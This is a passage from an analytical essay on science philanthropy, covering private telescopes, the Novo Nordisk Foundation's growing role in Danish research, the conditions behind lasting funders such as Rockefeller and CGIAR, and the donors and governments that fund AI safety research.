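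Europe's governments have faced fewer of these problems. The European Southern Observatory, which its member states fund, is building the Extremely Large Telescope in Chile. Its 39-metre mirror will collect about 1.7 times as much light as a 30-metre one. The telescope was under construction in November, according to the Irish Times' *Giant new telescope to search skies for unknown planets and threats* (2026), and it should open in 2029, before either American telescope.

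American astronomers might have kept up by building one telescope together. But GMT grew out of the Carnegie Institution's circle and TMT out of Caltech and the University of California, and the rivalry between the two groups goes back to Hale's time. Scientific American's *Behind Tomorrow's Telescopes* reports that nearly all of the dozens of scientists interviewed thought the next telescopes would be much nearer completion if the groups had collaborated. Private control had given each institution a reason to want its own telescope, which worked well when a foundation could pay for the whole project but became a problem once both groups needed the same $1.6 billion.

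### The Schmidt telescopes

In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced a space telescope and three observatories on the ground. The charity, which also funds AI safety, hopes to have all four working by 2029, according to Astronomy's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt to fund space telescope, three ground-based observatories* (2026).

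The space telescope, Lazuli, will have a 3-metre mirror, larger than Hubble's. In Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade’s End*, Schmidt Sciences' president calls it the first full-scale space observatory with private funding. Another of the four, the Deep Synoptic Array, is a radio telescope. If both succeed, donors will have entered space and radio astronomy, the two parts of the field that governments have led since the 1950s. Cheaper rockets make space telescopes easier for donors to fund, which fits the view that donors stayed out of space mainly because of cost.

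The ground projects avoid the price of one giant mirror by using many small ones. The Argus Array will have 1,200 small telescopes that together collect about as much light as an 8-metre mirror, according to *Former CEO of Google spearheads 4 next-gen telescopes*. Schmidt Sciences shares the cost with Alex Gerko, a financial trader. Arrays of small mirrors suit surveys and sudden events such as exploding stars, but they can't replace GMT or TMT, whose very wide mirrors show much finer detail.

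Argus will also leave its owner hardly any nights to divide between staff and visitors, because it will watch the whole northern night sky at once. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Developing the world’s largest sky-survey telescope* (2026) promises open access for everyone. The donors will have influenced astronomy mainly by choosing to fund this telescope rather than another.

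## The Novo Nordisk Foundation and Danish science

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a Danish charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. In 2025 it awarded DKK 10.9 billion (about €1.5 billion) in grants, mostly for work in Denmark, a country of six million people. Wellcome and HHMI became major funders after selling the companies they owned, but the foundation kept control of its own. By 2019 it was promising more money for research than the Danish state's two main research funds combined, and scientists in Copenhagen were arguing about how much influence this money gave the foundation.

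### Control with a minority of the shares

Danish law lets a foundation control a business permanently, which US law forbids for most private foundations. A company-owning foundation has no owners, and its board must follow its charter. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises these foundations. They are common in Denmark and accounted for 71 percent of the DKK 27.5 billion that private foundations promised to good causes in 2024, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Fonde uddeler 27,5 mia. kr. til almennyttige formål* (2025). The Novo Nordisk Foundation alone promised about 30 percent of the total.

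The foundation owns only about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's share capital but has a majority of the votes, because the company has two classes of shares. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, and the foundation holds all of the A shares. For example, if a company with the same voting rules had 24 A shares and 76 B shares, a foundation that owned all the A shares and four B shares would have 28 percent of the capital but 244 of the 316 votes, or 77 percent. The OpenAI Foundation also controls a company in which it owns a minority stake.

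The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* describes three steps by which the money reaches scientists. In 2025, Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, an enzyme maker the foundation also controls, paid DKK 15.4 billion in dividends to Novo Holdings, the foundation's wholly owned investment company. Novo Holdings paid the foundation DKK 6.0 billion and kept the rest to invest. The foundation then made grants from this dividend and its own investment returns.

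Unlike Wellcome, the foundation has a duty to its companies as well as to science. Its first stated objective is to give them a stable basis for their business. The board must therefore keep enough money to buy new shares if Novo Nordisk or Novonesis needs more capital.

### How the grants grew

The table separates awards, the sums the foundation promised in a given year, from payouts, the sums it paid. The two can differ a lot because a grant for a research centre may run for ten years. The last column compares payouts with total spending on research and development by Danish public institutions, regardless of who funded it, using figures from Danmarks Statistik (2025).

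| Year | Awarded (DKK million) | Paid out (DKK million) | Payouts as a percentage of public-sector R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,197 | – | – |
| 2013 | 689 | 784 | – |
| 2015 | 1,159 | 914 | 4 |
| 2018 | About 3,900 | About 1,700 | 7 |
| 2019 | About 4,900 | About 3,600 | 14 |
| 2021 | 8,799 | 4,843 | 17 |
| 2024 | 8,150 | 6,963 | 20 |
| 2025 | 10,913 | 7,678 | – |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 11,900 | Up to 9,800 | – |

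The high figure for 2010 comes from three large grants, which the foundation says made up 90 percent of that year's awards. According to its accounts, it received no dividend that year, so it must have drawn on its reserves.

Drug sales paid for the later growth in the foundation's awards, but Wegovy came too late to have started it. American regulators approved Wegovy only in June 2021, and by the end of that year awards were more than seven times the 2015 level. Most of the earlier money came from diabetes drugs. The board had also decided to spend more freely, adopting guidance that let the foundation pay out up to 4 percent of its accessible assets a year. In 2018 it set a target of about DKK 5 billion in annual payouts by 2023, almost triple the 2018 figure, and it nearly reached that target two years early.

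Between 2021 and 2025, the sales of all the Novo Nordisk Foundation's companies rose by 136 percent, partly through acquisitions, while the foundation's payouts rose by 59 percent and its awards by 24 percent. This is a looser link than Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School describes in Green (2026), *How Novo Nordisk's profits are reshaping global health funding*, where he says that a company-owning foundation's donations grow at much the same rate as its companies' revenue. Green's figure of DKK 10.1 billion for 2024 is higher than the table's because it also counts philanthropic investments, which the foundation may get back.

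### A falling share price and rising grants

Novo Nordisk lost ground to competitors in 2025, and its share price fell steeply. The value of the assets that Novo Holdings manages dropped from DKK 1.06 trillion to DKK 694 billion, which BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* attributes to the fall in Novo Nordisk's shares. The foundation's grant awards rose by 34 percent that year.

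The awards could rise because dividends depend on profits, and Novo Nordisk's operating profit fell by only 0.5 percent. The dividends Novo Holdings received from the two companies grew from DKK 13.0 billion to DKK 15.4 billion. A funder that has to sell shares to pay for its grants would have been affected by the lower share price much sooner.

The foundation is still vulnerable to a long fall in profits. In 2025 it awarded DKK 2.8 billion more than it earned, and Novo Nordisk expects its sales and operating profit to shrink by 4 to 12 percent in 2026. At the end of 2025 the foundation also owed DKK 26.8 billion on earlier grants, with DKK 8.8 billion due within a year, nearly one and a half times its latest dividend. It has DKK 38 billion in investments to draw on, so existing grantees look safe, and new awards would probably be cut first. About two thirds of what Novo Holdings manages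 is still in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis shares, so one company's troubles would affect the foundation far more than they would affect Wellcome.

The foundation responded to the company's troubles by using its votes. In the autumn of 2025, several Novo Nordisk directors left after disagreeing with the foundation about who should sit on the board, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company too. The foundation admits that this breaks its own governance principles and says he will serve for at most two or three years. Martin Jes Iversen of Copenhagen Business School argued in a December 2025 article, included in the school's list of *Media contributions*, that the foundation had harmed the Danish foundation model.

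### How much of Danish research it pays for

The 20 percent in the table for 2024 is an upper limit. By value, 79 percent of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 2025 grants went to activities in Denmark, according to its *Press* page. Applying that proportion to the 2024 payouts lowers the share to 16 percent. The true figure is lower still, because the foundation also pays for things other than research, such as new forests and nature reserves.

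Its share of competitive funding, which researchers have to apply for, is larger. DAMVAD Analytics' *Danske fondes tilsagn til forskning* (2021), written for the government's research policy council, counted the research awards of 19 Danish funds. The foundation awarded DKK 192 million in 2008, about 5 percent of the total, and DKK 3,060 million in 2019, or 32 percent. In 2019 the Independent Research Fund, which supports scientists' own ideas, awarded DKK 1,233 million, and the more applied Innovation Fund awarded DKK 1,550 million.

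| Research awards (DKK billion) | 2008 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Other private funds | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| State funds | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Each funder decided for itself what counted as research. The foundation's figure could be too high or too low, because it includes diabetes centres that treat patients as well as study them but leaves out a category called "other scientific" purposes.

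Danish politicians set aside about DKK 16 billion a year for research, according to *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, an undated guide from Omnibus, Aarhus University's newspaper. About half is basic funding, which universities can in principle spend as they like, but much of it is already committed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation therefore probably provides a much larger share of uncommitted research money than of all research money.

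Danish universities have come to depend more on private money. Danske Universiteter's *Tal om forskning og innovation 2026* (2026) reports that their private research income rose from just under DKK 2.2 billion in 2014 to DKK 5.6 billion in 2024. At the University of Copenhagen, external income of all kinds had reached DKK 2.9 billion a year by about 2017, almost as much as its basic state funding, according to University Post's *Foundation cash is tying up the university's funding for free research*. Outside funders had awarded DKK 15 billion to the projects then under way. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's three largest centres there had received DKK 2.35 billion, or 16 percent of that total if it includes all three grants.

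### The metabolism centre

In 2010 the foundation gave the University of Copenhagen DKK 885 million for a metabolism research centre. The newspaper Information reported that year that the idea had come from the foundation and that the university had not been planning one. Birgitte Nauntofte, the foundation's director, had contacted Ulla Wewer, the dean of health sciences and her former boss, and suggested that the university apply.

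Nauntofte and Wewer then formed the committee that approved the centre's strategy, management and budget. If Wewer left the committee, the foundation had to approve her replacement. Leif Søndergaard, a staff representative who also served on the university's board, called this the privatisation of public research. University Post's *Friends with benefits* (2017) retells the story.

If Information's account is right, the foundation chose the subject, found the host and kept a say in how the centre developed, which is strong evidence that it could set the research agenda. This doesn't mean the foundation told scientists what to conclude, and the centre's work may well have been good. In 2018 the foundation gave it another DKK 700 million, citing outstanding results.

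The foundation generally replies to such criticism that independent experts assess every research application and that researchers are free to choose their methods and publish what they find. Steffen Lüders, its head of communications, also told University Post that it distributes its grants in open competition. This is mostly true by number of grants, 79 percent of which came from open competitions in 2025. But those grants made up only 28 percent of the money, or DKK 3.1 billion, down from just over half in 2015. Most of the money now goes to projects that the foundation selects or develops in other ways, as it did with the metabolism centre.

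### What the critics say, and the replies

Allan Randrup Thomsen, a medical professor at the University of Copenhagen, told University Post that the faculty's priorities seemed to follow the foundation's to some extent. He compared the university to Finland, an independent country that always has to take Russia into account. He said he valued the company's support for Danish research, but admitted he was "reluctant to bite the hand that feeds me".

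He was speaking shortly after the university had made Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, Novo Nordisk's head of research, chairman of its board. Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen, a political scientist at Aarhus, saw no major problem with this because he thought conflicts of interest would be rare, the rules could deal with them, and a chairman could do nothing alone. The university had hurried the appointment through so that the government could not choose the chairman under a new law, which shows that a rich ally can protect a university from politicians. Krogsgaard Thomsen has since become the foundation's chief executive.

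The complaint about unpaid indirect costs is easier to check. The foundation lets universities claim up to 5 percent of a grant for financial administration, and scientists can budget for identifiable costs such as equipment. Lüders said the foundation could not support "unspecified costs". Under the agreements for the Copenhagen centres, the university pays for such things as rent and running the buildings. Another Danish funder, the Villum Foundation, allows up to 15 percent for unspecified overheads.

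If indirect costs ran at the same proportion as in NIH grants, the DKK 5.6 billion that Danish universities received from private sources in 2024 would have created about DKK 2.2 billion in further costs. That is more than a quarter of the basic funding for research, although funders' overhead payments would cover some of these costs.

Thomas Vils Pedersen, who represented Copenhagen's academic staff, thought the university should have politely refused some grants because they tied up its money in subjects it had not chosen. Thomas Bjørnholm, a former deputy head of the university, feared the university would become a "researcher hotel" with room only for people who brought their own funding. He wanted more private money, but with enough extra state funding to keep basic funds at 60 percent of the total. Dean Wewer answered that her faculty depended completely on external grants, which had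 helped it attract better scientists and publish more in leading journals. Those benefits are a good reason to take the money, but a faculty that depends on it completely would find it hard to refuse.

Adam Moe Fejerskov of the Danish Institute for International Studies makes a broader charge. He told Green that foundations of this kind mainly want to expand their companies' markets. Training doctors to diagnose diabetes, for example, helps patients and also creates customers for Novo Nordisk. The foundation runs its grants and its business separately, but the same board oversees both and has a formal duty to the companies. The foundation's recent spending fits Fejerskov's view less well, since only 27 percent of the money it awarded in 2025 was for medical research. The rest included funding for quantum computing, farming, forests and school meals.

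Ministers have been much warmer than the critics. Christina Egelund, then the minister for higher education and science, spoke at a foundation event in February 2023. In *The non-depletable resource* (Egelund, 2023), she praised the foundation's DKK 1.5 billion gift towards a Danish quantum computer and said that growing private grants would benefit everyone. She also reminded her audience of "the power you wield" and said that Denmark had to watch the balance between private and public funding, and between applied and fundamental research. She did not say what the right balance was or propose a rule to protect it.

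### Ten scientists in Copenhagen

*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) provides the best direct evidence on how private money affects scientists' choices. It draws on interviews with ten biomedical researchers at the University of Copenhagen in the autumn of 2016. Five worked in an ordinary department that taught medical students. The other five worked in two research centres with ten-year grants from one private foundation, which the study doesn't name but describes as linked to one of Denmark's largest drug companies. Some members of the two groups had laboratories across the hall from each other.

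The centre scientists had plenty of money, modern equipment and no formal teaching duties. All five said they could largely pursue the research that interested them, while four of the five department scientists said they could not. They were teaching more, joining colleagues' projects and changing topics in search of grants. One said it was very hard to get funding outside obesity, diabetes and ageing, and another said the faculty no longer had any physiologist for one important organ system.

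Both groups said they reworded their proposals to suit funders. More surprisingly, some of the centre scientists had also turned to safer or more commercial projects because they needed a steady flow of papers to win their next grants. HHMI's long appointments seem to have had the opposite effect on its investigators, possibly because HHMI promises several years of money to a particular scientist, whereas a ten-year grant to a centre leaves its younger members and group leaders competing for their own funds.

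Ten interviews can't show how common any of this is. Kladakis and colleagues picked the two groups because they already knew that one was rich and the other poor, and they describe the case as extreme. They couldn't judge whether the department scientists struggled because of their subjects or because others did better work. But the centre scientists agreed that they owed part of their success to working in fields that funders favoured.

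Grant records from 15 Danish funders support part of the interviewees' account. The top fifth of grant recipients received 75 percent of the money, and diabetes received a disproportionate share of disease-specific funding.

### Did the state spend less?

Danish public spending on science grew substantially from 2006 to 2013, then stagnated until 2017. Private funds' research awards nearly tripled during the stagnation, from DKK 2.9 billion in 2013 to DKK 8.3 billion in 2017. Private money may have crowded out public money, though the timing alone does not establish this. The most suggestive year is 2016, when state funds cut their awards from DKK 4.0 billion to DKK 3.0 billion and private funds raised theirs from DKK 3.2 billion to DKK 5.9 billion.

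But the stagnation began in 2013, when the Novo Nordisk Foundation was awarding less than DKK 700 million a year and ministers had little new private money to rely on. State funds also recovered to DKK 3.7 billion by 2019, although private awards stayed high. If the government had wanted the foundation to replace state spending, it would have had little reason to reverse the cut.

Between 2015 and 2024, research spending at Danish public institutions rose by DKK 12.1 billion, or 53 percent. The foundation's payouts rose by DKK 6.0 billion. Even if all of that money went to Danish public research, spending from all other sources grew by 28 percent before inflation. Those sources include the state, other foundations and the European Union, so the state's contribution may have grown slowly or hardly at all after inflation, though it seems not to have shrunk.

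There is better evidence that private money affected the balance between fields. Grant records for 2004 to 2016 show that public and private funders favoured much the same areas, with about 70 percent of the money going to seven fields in the natural and medical sciences. If the state had responded to the foundation's grants by spending its own money elsewhere, public funds should instead have moved towards subjects that private donors neglect.

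Kladakis and colleagues suggest that private grants attract public ones. A well-funded centre publishes more, which helps its scientists win money from the research councils too. The university also contributes to rent and buildings, which directs basic funding towards the same research. Both effects are plausible, and the second is almost certain because the contribution is part of the centres' agreements. But the state may also have favoured biology and medicine for its own reasons, since Denmark was already strong in both and had a large drug industry.

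Testing this would require comparing public grants for metabolism with those for another field, such as kidney research, before and after the foundation's big awards. The sociologist Heine Andersen (2024) suspects that Danish research has shifted from pure curiosity towards useful and commercial aims, but he writes that analyses of the consequences hardly exist and that no Danish institute is responsible for producing them. Much of the relevant research also depends on the funders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is paying for a Copenhagen Business School project, running until 2029, on how big funding changes universities, and Thomsen's professorship is named after the foundation. The foundation is also one of ten funders behind *Forskningslandskabet i Danmark*, a report on competitive research money by Andersen and Schneider (2026).

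## What the lasting funders had in common

None of the six kinds of funder compared here pays for most of the research in a broadly defined field. Cancer Research UK, the telescope donors and the Novo Nordisk Foundation lead only by narrower measures. The telescope donors, who had the clearest lead, had the least influence over the science.

| Funder | Led by budget share? | Set direction? | Source of income | What kept the state or industry from displacing it |
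|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | No; about 15% of public and charitable health research in Britain (2022) | Yes, most clearly in genomics | Investments, after selling its drug company | It owns a leading genomics institute and can start projects when the research council has no spare money |
| Cancer Research UK | Yes, for direct spending on cancer research in Britain: 48% (2022) | Partly, through its institutes and joint programmes | Donations and legacies | State funders spend proportionally less on cancer, and public money covers some of the universities' indirect costs |
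| HHMI | No; it spends about one fortieth of what NIH awards | Yes, by choosing scientists more than subjects | Investments, after selling Hughes Aircraft | NIH can't easily give so few people so much money and freedom |
| Gates Foundation | No; 19% of neglected disease research, compared with NIH's 44% (2023) | Yes, especially on malaria eradication and late trials | Its founders' fortune, which it will spend by 2045 | Companies can't recover their costs, and governments have left some large trials unfunded |
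| Telescope donors | Yes for large optical telescopes, no for astronomy | Very little; the observatories chose the research | Separate gifts from many donors | Private observatories came first and helped to keep the national one small |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Only for competitive grants, as Denmark's largest funder in 2019 | Yes, in metabolism research | Dividends from companies it controls, and investments | The state pays for the universities, and the foundation's grants grew faster than the state's |

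### Six possible conditions

In four of the six cases, the funders had self-renewing income or very large wealth. Wellcome, HHMI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are funded by investment returns or dividends, and the Gates Foundation has enough money to last until its planned closure. The other two cases don't meet this condition, because Cancer Research UK has to raise its money every year and most of the telescope donors gave only once. A looser condition, that money keeps arriving from some source for decades, would fit all six cases, but it would do little more than restate that the funders lasted.

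In all six cases, the funder's legal form protected its independence from government. Ordinary charities have that protection too, so it can't explain why these funders lasted and others didn't. Only HHMI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation owe much to an unusual legal form, and HHMI's at first mainly protected Howard Hughes.

Economic theory would suggest that the lasting funders took on tasks that governments or companies had reason to leave undone. This clearly describes only the Gates Foundation. It partly describes Wellcome, since the Medical Research Council could not afford to sequence much human DNA, and the telescope donors before the federal government began building at Kitt Peak. Cancer Research UK is the clearest counterexample, because governments are keen to fund cancer research. HHMI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation also work mostly in fields that public funders favour.

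Murray sorts science donors by how close the research is to practical use and how much money the field already gets from others. HHMI adds to well-funded basic research, while the Gates Foundation fills gaps in applied research. Donors generally seem drawn to applied work. Of the money given to leading American universities in gifts of more than $10 million, 73 percent went to applied fields, mainly medicine, compared with 56 percent of federal funding. One of Murray's examples is David Koch's $100 million gift to MIT in 2007 for a cancer institute, whose scientists also had more than 100 grants from government agencies and foundations.

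All six found something important that one donor could afford, although none could have paid for its whole field. HHMI can pay for a scientist's laboratory, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation for a research centre. The human genome is the closest to an exception, because Wellcome paid for only a third of the sequencing and relied on NIH for most of the rest. Telescopes eventually became too expensive, and both groups of private owners asked the National Science Foundation for help once the next ones cost $2 billion or more. This is the closest these histories come to a before-and-after test, because the price rose while the institutions and the science stayed much the same.

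All six also now depend on state funding of the surrounding universities, salaries and training, as HHMI's managers said. Even though private telescopes have been important in astronomy, the federal government paid for 67 percent of university astronomy research in fiscal 2024 and nonprofits paid for 5 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). Those figures leave out independent observatories, and another 19 percent came from the universities' own funds, which include some old gifts. Astronomy was an exception before the National Science Foundation existed, when donors paid for the telescopes from Lick to Palomar.

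In five cases, the funder had some control over a facility, dataset or group of people. Wellcome owns the Sanger Institute, Cancer Research UK provides core funding for four institutes, and HHMI employs its investigators. The Gates Foundation has its own institute for developing products, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation had a seat on the committee that approved its metabolism centre's strategy and budget. The telescope donors are the exception because they gave control to the observatories. They also had the least influence on research, which supports a link between control and the power to set research agendas. Their case also shows that private money can stay important without that control.

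### The trouble with studying survivors

A condition that most lasting funders share may be just as common among funders that disappeared. Suppose 100 foundations each start a field, 80 have endowments, and 10 are still important fifty years later, including 8 with endowments. One in ten foundations lasted, both among those with endowments (8 of 80) and among those without (2 of 20). But a researcher who studies only the survivors may conclude that endowments help, because 8 of the 10 have them.

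Wealth is especially likely to mislead as a common trait, because funders become famous enough to study partly by being rich. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* examined nearly a million American grants to research and higher education from 2010 to 2019. The 200 largest funders, or 0.3 percent of the total, gave 66 percent of the money. Any list of well-known American science funders will come mostly from those 200, so wealth will look necessary for lasting influence whether or not it is.

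The tax records also suggest that donor loyalty is common. A donor that supported an institution one year had a 69 percent chance of supporting it again the next, and after seven years in a row the chance was nearly 90 percent. Some of this loyalty may be to local institutions, since 35 percent of grants stayed in the donor's home state, about seven times what random giving would produce. The records cover only ten years, so finding out which donors stay for fifty requires histories of foundations that led a field and then lost the lead.

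### Rockefeller and molecular biology

In 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation began paying scientists to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to biology. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the programme, named the new subject molecular biology. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he mostly made small, targeted grants instead of endowing whole institutions, partly because money was tight in the Depression. The grants supported Linus Pauling's research on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes control metabolism. CSPO also credits the foundation with much of the early funding for the Cambridge laboratory where Francis Crick and James Watson worked on DNA, which the Medical Research Council later helped fund.

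Weaver had not wanted federal money to take over the field, but once it had, he planned the foundation's 1951 exit and moved its science money into agriculture.

Rockefeller met most of the conditions when it left. It had an endowment and legal independence, it could afford useful projects, and the state was building a rich university system around it. But it no longer had a task that others were neglecting, and it had never controlled the laboratories it paid for.

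The first of these can't be the whole explanation. HHMI became an important funder of the same science decades later, when NIH was far larger. By 2010 it was spending $738 million a year on research, which CSPO compares to the budget of a middle-sized NIH institute. Unlike Rockefeller, HHMI employed its scientists. It was also less free to leave the field, because its tax category requires it to conduct medical research, while Rockefeller could switch fields whenever it liked. Henry Wellcome's will and the expectations of Cancer Research UK's donors impose similar limits.

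This suggests a seventh condition, a purpose that ties the funder to its field, though only half of the lasting cases meet it. The Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation can fund other things, and the telescope donors could stop after one gift.

Rockefeller's later behaviour suggests that it habitually left the fields it funded. In 1984 it returned to molecular biology to fund research on rice, which had no DNA map yet. Scientists it supported had made one by 1988, and more than 700 people from about 30 countries eventually took part in the programme. The foundation ended the programme in 2000.

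### Rockefeller, Ford and the crop research centres

In the 1960s the Rockefeller and Ford foundations supported four international crop research centres, in the Philippines, Mexico, Colombia and Nigeria. By 1971 the centres needed about $10 million a year, according to SourceWatch's wiki article *Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research*. That year, after the foundations had met the World Bank and United Nations agencies to discuss the future of such research, a group of donors set up a shared funding system, now called CGIAR. The World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* says the system was meant to scale up what the two foundations had begun.

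The governments of high-income countries provided most of CGIAR's funding in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the SoAR Foundation's *Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020). *Evolution of CGIAR Funding*, by Beintema and Echeverría, lists every donor that has provided at least 5 percent of the funding in any decade since the 1980s, and neither Rockefeller nor Ford is among them.

The two foundations had endowments, independence and, at first, a project they could afford. They gave up their leading role on purpose. Each centre had its own board, and under the new system the donors made decisions by consensus, so no single funder was in charge. Rich governments also had a reason to take over, because better crops were a popular form of aid. By 2014 CGIAR was spending more than $1 billion a year, and even a tenth of that was far more than the original centres had cost the foundations.

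The foundations kept their influence after losing the lead. The four founding centres still accounted for close to 40 percent of spending by CGIAR's centres in 2019, so a choice that two private funders made in the 1960s still affects where public money goes. A foundation that wanted to change agriculture might well prefer this to funding the centres indefinitely.

### The conditions that remain

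The contrast cases change how much weight each condition deserves:

- Money that lasts for decades, projects that one donor can afford and a state-funded research system all seem important today, but Rockefeller had all three in 1951 and still left molecular biology.
- Control of a facility, dataset or group of people separates the cases best. Five of the six lasting funders had it. Rockefeller never had it in molecular biology, and the crop centres' founders gave it up.
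- A purpose that ties the funder to its field probably helps, but half of the lasting cases did without one.
- A task that others leave alone helps a funder get started, but most of the lasting funders stayed in fields that governments also paid for.
- Legal independence is too common to explain much.

A foundation that already intends to stay is more likely to build an institute or hire scientists, so that intention could partly explain both the control and the long stay. Like the other six, the two contrast cases come from a search made with the outcome known in advance. They can show that a condition isn't enough by itself, but not how much it improves a funder's chances.

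### Philanthropy's share across fields

Data on whole fields avoid some of this problem, because they include subjects in which no private funder became famous. At American universities in fiscal 2024, nonprofits paid for 20 percent of research in political science, 19 percent in economics and 16 percent in law, but only 6 percent in biology and biomedicine and 3 percent in computer science. The first three are small fields that get relatively little federal money. The federal government paid for 21 percent of political science research, compared with 61 percent of biology and biomedicine. This fits the idea that donors matter more where costs are low and the government pays for a smaller share, though the data cover only one year. Anthropology is a counterexample, since it is smaller than any of the three but gets only 7 percent of its research money from nonprofits.

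Estimates of philanthropy's share of research spending at universities as a whole depend heavily on how much of the universities' own money counts as philanthropy. Murray estimated that philanthropy provided almost 30 percent of research spending at the 50 leading American research universities in 2009. That estimate includes $2.4 billion from foundations and similar sources and all $4.3 billion of the universities' own money, out of about $25 billion in total. If only a quarter of the universities' money came from past gifts, as Conn et al. (2025) assume, the share would be about 14 percent.

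*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* has the opposite problem. Its figure of $30 billion a year is based on gifts and can't show how universities spent most of them. Donors earmark only 30 to 40 percent of their gifts to universities for research, and grants that the tax forms explicitly describe as for research or health total nearly $4 billion a year.

### Does private money attract public money or replace it?

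A funder that draws in public money gains influence beyond its own budget, while one that displaces public money may increase its share of the field's funding without making the field any larger. Murray calls the question of which effect philanthropy has "notoriously difficult to assess effectively" and found in 2012 that scholars had not documented even the basic relationship between government and philanthropic funding of research. The main difficulty is that a promising discovery attracts both public and private funders. If their grants for a subject rise together, either may have drawn in the other, or both may have responded to the same discovery.

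The clearest estimate of crowding out in these cases is the drop of about a third in NIH funding for HHMI's investigators, but that doesn't mean biology as a whole received less. The British study of medical research found that charity and government money led companies to spend more, but it could not separate the effects of the two.

At American universities, the growth of philanthropic funding relative to federal funding has varied by period. Murray found that philanthropic funding kept pace with federal funding from 2000 to 2009. Between 2014 and 2018, federal funding of university research grew by 10 percent and nonprofit funding by 37 percent. From 2018 to 2024, federal funding grew by 54 percent and nonprofit funding by 23 percent. Nonprofits may have filled gaps and then eased off when the government spent more. But two periods are too few to establish a pattern, none of these figures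 is adjusted for inflation, and the pandemic disrupted the second period.

It is similarly unclear whether the Gates Foundation crowded out other donors to CGIAR. The foundation provided 1 percent of CGIAR's money in the 2000s and 10 percent in the 2010s, more than any donor except the United States. Over the same period the World Bank's share fell from 11 to 5 percent, Canada's from 6 to 1 percent and Japan's from 4 to 1 percent. But Japan's share had already fallen from 11 percent in the 1990s to 4 percent in the 2000s, before the foundation was a major donor. CGIAR's total spending also more than doubled between 2006 and 2014, so the World Bank could have lost half its share while giving about as much as before. Canada's fall is too steep to explain this way, though Beintema and Echeverría don't show that the foundation's arrival caused it.

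A better test would use a case where private money rose for reasons unrelated to the research. A jump in a company's dividends might qualify, so Denmark is an obvious place to look. But the test would be imperfect even there, because the success of Novo Nordisk's diabetes drugs may have persuaded public funders to support metabolism research too.

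## Who pays for AI safety research and who sets its direction

Philanthropy pays for most of the AI safety research done outside AI companies, and one donor, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of the philanthropic money. If the companies' own research is included, philanthropy is probably no longer the largest source of funding. Any total is a rough estimate because the companies publish very little about what they spend.

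### What donors and governments spend

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruiting new people. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

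The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a funding platform and one of the smaller donors in the last group.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
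| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Others | $22m | $118m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

The totals are probably a little too high, because Manifund counts money twice when one donor gives through another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient also includes an $85 million fund for work on global catastrophic risks in general. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave 86 percent of its 2025 grants to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The 2026 column includes plans as well as grants already made. Longview has taken its $200 million target off its website, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

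Among governments, Britain's spending is the easiest to identify. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs the Alignment Project, whose first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million of this, a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), and Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences also back the project. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, is putting £59 million into a separate programme, Safeguarded AI.

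The main new American programme is AI Forge, which two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run jointly. Its second round offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for a year's work. European Union spending on AI safety is hard to separate because EU programmes for "trustworthy AI" also pay for work on privacy and fairness.

If ARIA's programme lasts five years and the government-funded part of the Alignment Project lasts one or two, together they cost perhaps $30 million to $45 million a year. Governments also pay the staff of their own AI institutes and fund some university research. A reasonable guess for total government spending is $50 million to $200 million a year.

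### Counting with and without the companies

Comparing the donors with the companies requires annual spending figures, but the donors' figures are mostly commitments, some of which cover several years. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might act against their users, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. If recipients spend half of each year's grants in the same year and half in the next, the $566 million in grants from 2025 and $1,852 million from 2026 would lead to about $1.2 billion of spending in 2026.

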